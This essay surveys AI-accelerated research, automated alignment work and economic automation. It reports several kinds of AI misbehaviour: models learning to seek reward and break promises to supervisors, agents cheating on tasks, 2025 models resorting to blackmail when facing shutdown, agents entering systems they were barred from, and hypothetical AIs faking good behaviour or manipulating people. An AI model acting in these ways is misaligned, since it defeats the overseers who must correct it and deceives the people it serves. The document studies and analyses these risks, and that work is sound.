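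People still make the large decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes people setting the company's priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale up a system or pause it. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This may be changing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

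Faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily bring better models sooner, since a company may still be waiting for chips or good ideas. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put Anthropic's pace without AI at about 1.2 times the old rate.

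Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

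In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

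A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI may have begun to contribute more after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview. So a doubling is plausible at one company, but nobody has shown that the whole industry has sped up that much.

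### What a benchmark can check

People can delegate some research safely without following every step, as long as they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each one, agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, measured the result on public benchmarks, and used the scores to improve the method.

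The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. Eight hours is a short time for research, and the agents could try many more methods, but a company can also give its agents that advantage.

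Models do much worse when they have to judge research without a score to guide them. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

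Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. So even the best model's score is close to what guessing could produce, and a score slightly below chance doesn't show that a model tends to pick the worse research. But the newer models had not caught up with people, although AI had meanwhile proved famous theorems.

The difference probably comes from feedback. An agent that proposes a way to reduce deception gets a score within the hour, and even a method that sounded foolish would score well if it worked. Someone choosing between two research programmes may wait years to learn which was better, and may never learn how the rejected one would have turned out. Experts can supply labels instead, but if people match those labels only 77% of the time, the labels are a much noisier guide than a benchmark.

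*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and so includes designing benchmarks. Agents can already do much of the experimental work, but conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. A company could therefore have thousands of agents improving its models' scores on honesty benchmarks before anyone knew whether those scores measured the kind of honesty that matters in a much more capable model.

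Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can work around poor judgment. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, including bad ones, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. This approach would suit Chen and colleagues' agents well, because testing a bad idea takes them only half an hour on one chip. It would work less well for ideas that take a year to test.

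A commenter on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same one. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If ten reviewers err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the ten are copies that always agree, the chance is still 20%. The commenter adds that every part of research requires judgment, even choosing what to plot, so people can't just check a few important decisions and trust the rest.

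### Why wider training may not help

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position helped correct the agent's goal. Developers might likewise train a research AI on as many kinds of task as possible, so that fewer situations are new to it and more proxy goals fail during training.

One proxy goal could persist despite all this variety. A model might learn to do whatever it predicts will score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. When developers add a new kind of task, a reward-seeker predicts what will score well there too, so it scores as well as a model that tries to do what people intend. Adding tasks helps only if the two goals call for different actions on them. That happens only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases training rewards the reward-seeker.

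Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both behave the same way whenever the grader is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task.

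Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

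To check whether the late version had just become more responsive to any document about what somebody wants, the researchers also set pairs of other authorities against each other on questions of coding style. The models' sensitivity to these authorities' preferences changed little during training, while their tendency to side with the grader generally rose. This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run.

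Reward seeking may not increase in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the kind of training may matter more than the amount. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the experiment on them can't show how strongly a finished product would seek reward.

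Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why traits become more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a company does a million training runs. If it divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100,000 runs. If it divides them among 10,000 kinds, the trick can earn a reward in only 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all million runs either way, so variety gives it an advantage over narrow tricks.

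Sincerely doing what people intend can work across many tasks, as can reward-seeking. Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI showed that training in good behaviour can carry over to very different tests. Training on varied tasks should therefore help remove crude proxies such as "go right", but it can't determine whether a model becomes sincere or reward-seeking. A grader's mistakes can favour reward-seeking by rewarding behaviour that people didn't intend, so developers may gain more from making graders accurate than from adding tasks.

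This matters especially for research, because graders are weakest where people find the work hard to judge. A reward-seeking AI researcher would do excellent work on a benchmark that measured the right thing. But if asked which safety method a company should use for its next model, it might recommend the one most likely to impress its reviewers, while an AI that wanted the next model to be safe would sometimes recommend a different one. The two can therefore behave differently once the work shifts from measurable goals to research judgment, even if they work in the same laboratory and write the same kind of code as before.

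Familiar work doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheat on tasks and found large differences between models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. All of them cheated without being in a transformed world. They faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference probably comes from how developers built and trained them.

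If a company gave its agents 10,000 research tasks a day and they cheated at the lowest rate, 0.8%, people would have to find 80 cases of cheating a day among 9,920 honest results. Agents might face the temptation to cheat less often in real research than in these scenarios, but a false result can mislead everyone who builds on it.

### Whether the hard problems have arrived

Gray Swan's results also give some support to optimists, since the best model cheats very little. Leike's January 2026 essay describes similar progress. In early 2025, several companies' models lied often or cheated on programming tests, and most would resort to blackmail in tests where people were about to shut them down. Anthropic then added some training examples aimed at this kind of behaviour, and Leike reports that it fell essentially to zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also cites audits in which one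 AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025.

Leike wrote before the summer of 2026, when agents from several companies got into real systems they were not supposed to enter. The earlier improvements may have been real, but those incidents show that good audit results were not enough.

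Leike's plan requires people only to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike thinks this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because alignment researchers can read and understand the work of an AI at their own level. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, such an AI could work it out too, and probably faster.

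Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger argues that developers have not yet encountered the main problems expected to make alignment hard. One is supervising systems smarter than people. Developers can now read a record of what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable and correct the model if it wasn't. If the model's work became too complicated for them to understand, they would no longer know when to correct it.

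Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a company. Success at such tasks often depends on gathering money and influence, so training would reward an AI for seeking them. With enough of this training, the AI might become a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to fake good behaviour, because developers who saw its real goals would change them. Once it was faking successfully, its rewards would no longer shape its goals, so those goals could become arbitrarily bad.

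At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. By late 2025, he still found it the most worrying possibility, but thought developers had hardly encountered it because they had done little training of this kind. By contrast, he lowered his estimate of the chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model from between 5 and 10% to between 1 and 5%, after larger models didn't show the problem. Agents now work for days at a time, so training may have moved closer to what Hubinger fears, but how long an agent runs in use doesn't show how long its training tasks were.

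Leike is more optimistic than Hubinger, but their views overlap. Leike also calls the alignment of superhuman models unsolved and says that developers are still working "on easy mode". Hubinger thinks using AI for alignment research is a very good plan. They differ mainly over whether developers will have a trustworthy AI researcher before they face the hard problems. Hubinger warns that developers may have to solve some of those problems first to make the researcher trustworthy, and that a company in a race may not have time to wait for the AI's answers.

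Progress on today's models can't settle this question, because it was made on behaviour that people could recognize as bad. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives some evidence for each side. Basic methods for extending human supervision to stronger models have worked better than Greenblatt expected, but Greenblatt still expects many things to break once models are very superhuman.

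### How much progress fits into a wait

Leike describes the path to an automated alignment researcher as a series of incremental improvements, which lets developers update their safeguards along the way. But people need time to learn from each improvement, and they can't tell from its size how much time they will have.

Suppose a company produces a new model whenever it has made what used to be six months' progress, and its staff need eight weeks to understand each one. At the old pace, they have 26 weeks before the next model arrives. At twice the pace, they have 13, which is still enough. At four times the pace, they have six and a half, so they are still studying one model when its successor starts work, even though successive models differ by no more than they did at the old pace.

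Some companies have begun to wait before using new models for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic can now make as much progress in 14 days as it used to make in 28. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the equivalent would be 18 to 42 days.

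Two weeks is long enough to run a prepared set of tests, but people may take much longer to discover a problem they were not looking for. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Tests may also become less informative, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

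Amodei also proposed a law that would make frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would have been long enough to find the Medicare breach. If progress were twice as fast as before, the wait would cover as much progress as used to take four to six months.

Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors can keep working.

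OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily research can shift to models that a restriction doesn't cover. The company required its Astra models to run in more secure environments, and in the following week the computing power it used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of that fall. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to improve safety, as Anthropic intends. If the company knows what to fix, six weeks of extra security work is much more useful than three days.

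AI research necessarily changes the AI, because its purpose is to produce a better model. But the new model doesn't have to start work on its successor the day its training ends. Research can pause more safely than an AI defending a hospital's network, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. So the strong claim fails if it means that AI research must move faster than humans can supervise it. The weak claim is more convincing, because a company that waits 90 days alone gives each rival 90 days to catch up or pull ahead.

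## Automating most of the economy

A company that waits 90 days before using a new model can study it while the world stays much the same. If AI were automating most of the economy, the world would change during the wait. An economy growing at 2.5% a year expands by about 0.6% in 90 days, while one growing at 25% a year expands by 5.7%, which is more than two years of growth at the lower rate.

In ten years, growth of 2.5% a year multiplies output by about 1.3, while growth of 25% multiplies it by about 9.3. At the lower rate, output would take 90 years to grow that much. Even the faster growth would be gradual, though, so if developers retrained an AI every January, it would never work in an economy more than a quarter larger than the one it had just learned from. If they trained it only once, it would end the decade in an economy about nine times as large, probably with industries that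 were absent from its training data.

If the world changes by at most *d* between one update and the next, then after *n* updates it has changed by at most *n* × *d*, so it can end up very different even when *d* is small. Optimists about gradual change usually focus on the change per update, while pessimists focus on the total. Which one matters depends on what people update along the way, including their own standards for judging the AI.

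### Why the change might be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They predict that it will transform the economy over decades, in small steps with plenty of time between them. They distinguish inventing an AI method, turning it into products, getting people to adopt those products, and reorganizing firms, laws and habits around them. They call the last stage diffusion, and it can stay slow even when invention is fast.

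Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had hardly raised productivity. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes like this are hard to catch in advance, and expect hospitals, courts and insurers to keep adopting complex AI slowly.

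They also argue that widely cited statistics exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight without changing what most of them do. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

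The forecast might change if it were based on a different precedent. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example, but gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early. An IMF article (2025) notes that railways, steam-powered machinery and computers once raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, and argues that economics and history give reason to be wary of extreme predictions.

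Some critics accept the slow pace but not the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that people turned to mental work when machines replaced their muscles, and asks what will be left for them to do once machines replace their brains too. Both objections are about how much AI will eventually change, so a slow pace doesn't answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see that far ahead. They also concede that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

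If they are right, AI will keep learning from the world it is changing. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their picture, in which AI advances through feedback from real use, with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI emerges from a fairly isolated laboratory. An AI that improves through use learns about the new economy gradually, while one that emerges from a laboratory might have to learn much more about it at once.

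### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow down. They note that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI can do nearly all the mental work of research, total research effort should therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

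They use a standard formula from growth economics to estimate how much effort a century of progress would take:

growth rate of technology = *a* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and dividing by *A*^2.4 accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. For technology to advance ten times as fast, effort first has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Discoveries then get harder ten times as quickly, so to sustain that pace effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Altogether, research effort has to increase about 620-fold.

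Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after AI has caught up with human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That leaves a lot of room for error, but research also needs laboratories and experiments, so they raise the increase required for a tenfold speed-up to 10,000-fold. In a footnote they try a harsher assumption, under which some experiments have to run one after another and extra thinking helps less and less. They admit that the case for a tenfold speed-up then "no longer seems clear".

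They also expect robots to build the factories that make more robots. In their example, automated factories could double in number every two years if they built only more factories, but they use a quarter of their capacity to make other goods, so their number grows by 75% every two years. After ten years there would be about 16 times as many.

AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who doubts that growth models can be trusted this far outside experience. Clancy calculates that ten years of 20% annual growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's rate, roughly the time it took people to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. Economists choose simplifying assumptions that do little harm under ordinary conditions, but they can't tell which ones would still be harmless at ten times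 the speed, so their models also have a distribution-shift problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how faster technological change would affect the people in charge. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. Because people can't speed up with the technology, it would be like living through a century of change while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

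### What 2026 showed

By late 2026 there was some evidence for each side. AI had settled famous mathematical problems within days, and METR estimated that models at one leading company were improving about twice as fast as before. That is far from a tenfold speed-up across all technology, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Waymo's taxis had reached only 15 American cities in 17 years, and volunteers were repairing software flaws much more slowly than AI was finding them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, in which AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can adapt to them.

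However, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments has held up poorly. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but a year later AI was completing a large share of the research tasks at the companies that build it. People still directed that work, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it makes their thesis less secure. Their figure for working hours also dates from 2024, before AI agents could finish a day's programming on their own, so it is weak evidence about offices now.

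Economic output would be the clearest test. Growth of 25% a year would be obvious without a careful survey, and no large economy has come close to it. This doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because their fast decade begins only when AI can match human researchers at nearly everything.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the speed of automation matters less than where it leads. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Citizens vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending.

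AI could remove this dependence even if every AI does what it is told. A firm automates its accounts department because a rival has done so, and a ministry lets AI assess taxes because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Each decision looks sensible. But firms that keep people closely involved lose business to those that don't, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

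The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and tends to be less accountable to its people. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so this outcome isn't inevitable, but it already had strong institutions and continued to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that some remedies could backfire. For example, if the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would come to rely on it just as it stopped needing them.

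Their argument also suggests how a proxy goal could go wrong in an automated economy. Suppose people train an AI to run a power company and reward it for profit, hoping that it will serve households well. While households do most of the spending, the company usually makes money by giving them what they want. Over ten years, automated factories and data centres begin to outbid households for electricity, and leaving homes short of power becomes the most profitable choice. The AI's goal hasn't changed, and its mix of customers may have changed only slightly in any one year. Retraining it every year on the latest prices would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

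In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. A government that automated in stages and watched wages for signs of trouble might therefore be reassured until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

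Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out the people who would fight back. Every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, but historically people have organized and pushed technologies in other directions. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is a small example. The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it.

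Jedlička also expects that anticipation of powerful AI could by itself cause upheaval. Resistance might then reduce how much the world changes overall but make some of the individual changes larger. For example, an AI could operate through several quiet years and then have to operate during a general strike.

### Old concepts in a new world

Even an AI that means well has to work out what its instructions mean in a world that the people who wrote them never saw. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that this is partly a philosophical task. An AI asked to be honest and harmless learns these words from cases people already understand, then has to decide how they apply to new ones. Philosophers do something similar when they compare general principles with their intuitions about familiar cases, which serve as their training data, and revise both until they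 fit.

There may be no single correct way to extend a concept to new situations. Two people who share most of their values can still disagree about whether medical researchers should experiment on pigs. An AI could therefore reason without error and still extend a concept in a way that people would reject after thinking it over. Carlsmith expects very capable AIs to know how people would extend their concepts, and worries more about whether the AIs will do the same. Developers would have trouble checking, because no experiment can show that an ethical answer is wrong.

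People also encounter situations unlike any they know. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that people have trained to raise its company's share price. The AI makes half-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned, the government then bans the bears and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only ones in existence. The bears are prestigious, good listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

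Few people have a ready opinion about whether the AI did anything wrong. Armstrong thinks their verdict may depend on which comparison they think of first, such as pets or servants. Armstrong also notes that people usually handle strange new cases without disaster. But if developers asked a thousand people about the bears and trained the next AI on their answers, they would be treating first impressions as a settled standard.

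### When asking changes the answer

Carlsmith's most worrying example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear how much emotional rhetoric is acceptable. People have rough customs about this for parents, teachers and advertisers, who can only partly predict how others will respond. A highly capable AI could predict people's responses far better, so it would constantly face choices that those customs don't cover.

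Suppose a company wants to buy a small town and build an automated factory there, and the council asks an AI to inform residents without manipulating them. The AI predicts that 70% will agree to sell if its report begins with the payment, but only 30% if it begins with the loss of their neighbourhood. Both reports contain the same true facts. The AI could ask the residents which order they consider fair, but the way it described the choice would influence their answer, and it can predict which description would lead them to prefer each order.

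In this example, people could settle the matter with a coin toss for each household. They could also have one adviser argue for the sale and another against it. Such rules work best when people agree on them before the AI knows which result each would favour. The AI would still choose which facts to include and how to answer each resident's questions. Carlsmith adds that asking people may also fail because the situation is too complicated to explain or because there is no time.

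Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise, because they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they're right, existing customs might need only modest changes. But an AI no more persuasive than a good salesman could still have a large effect if it advised everyone in the country.

Carlsmith thinks the worry is limited, because people make philosophical mistakes all the time without causing catastrophe, and the same will be true of most mistakes AIs make. A mistake is catastrophic only if it permanently sets people on the wrong path. The most dangerous acts are also among the easiest to recognize. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure about something less clear, it can often ask.

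The hardest cases may also matter least. Someone who values life, for example, can be unsure whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive without worrying much about it. Developers could therefore first build AIs that reliably avoid flagrant harms, then use their help with the subtler questions. Carlsmith doubts that questions about manipulation can wait that long, because people will be talking to these AIs and relying on what they say throughout the work. An AI that starts out honest might also reflect on honesty, decide that something else matters more, and begin to deceive people.

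### When updating helps

Regular retraining deals with a changing world when people can still recognize a good result and the AI hasn't influenced their test. If an AI plans food deliveries, people can see whether the food arrived, however large the economy has grown. They can retrain the AI every month on new roads and products, so it only has to cope with a month of change at a time. Mistakes also have to be repairable within that month, and people have to keep up with the pace of change. An economy growing 25% a year grows as much in 40 days as one growing 2.5% a year does in a full year, so a yearly review would have to happen about nine times a year to cover the same amount of growth each time.

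If people judge each version of an AI by comparing it with the previous one, updating it only moves the reference point, as with the users who got used to a chatbot that became slightly more flattering every week. An AI adviser that decides which kinds of persuasion are acceptable could drift in the same way, and the people checking it might not object, because its advice could have shifted their own views too.

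*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* offers a more hopeful comparison with breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. Christiano thinks the results would probably stay friendly across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding at each stage, he thinks their friendliness might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. The breeders would then improve along with the people they were judging. But each generation of breeders would have to be as friendly as it seemed, because it would choose the next.

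A company can test a recommender by keeping some users on an old version, but nobody can keep a random sample of people in an earlier economy to measure the effects of automation. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that there are few outside reference points for measuring how well a whole society serves its people. Some measures would still be meaningful, such as child mortality, whether households can afford electricity, and whether voters can remove a government that wants to stay.

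Fixed standards can't settle everything, though, since people in 1925 would have rejected some of the past century's best changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the spread of universal human rights and the later waves of feminism among these. People came to accept such changes largely through open argument, in which they could hear the other side and change their minds again. Manipulation by an AI would be more dangerous than an ordinary error about pigs or teddy bears, because it would damage this process, which is also people's best means of noticing the AI's other mistakes.

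An AI that runs much of the economy has to keep working in whatever world results, whereas one that cures cancer can finish before its work changes the world. A large total distance from the training world is therefore unavoidable for this task. But no single AI has to cover all of that distance, and automation doesn't require people to cover it in ten years. Output per person in rich countries rose by a comparable amount over the twentieth century, slowly enough for parents, schools and courts to adjust.

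Competition between countries could prevent a slow transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country stopped requiring building permits and let automated industry grow as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries could keep requiring permits and fall behind, or drop the requirement too. A country that wanted to spread the change over 90 years would probably need its rivals to agree to do the same.
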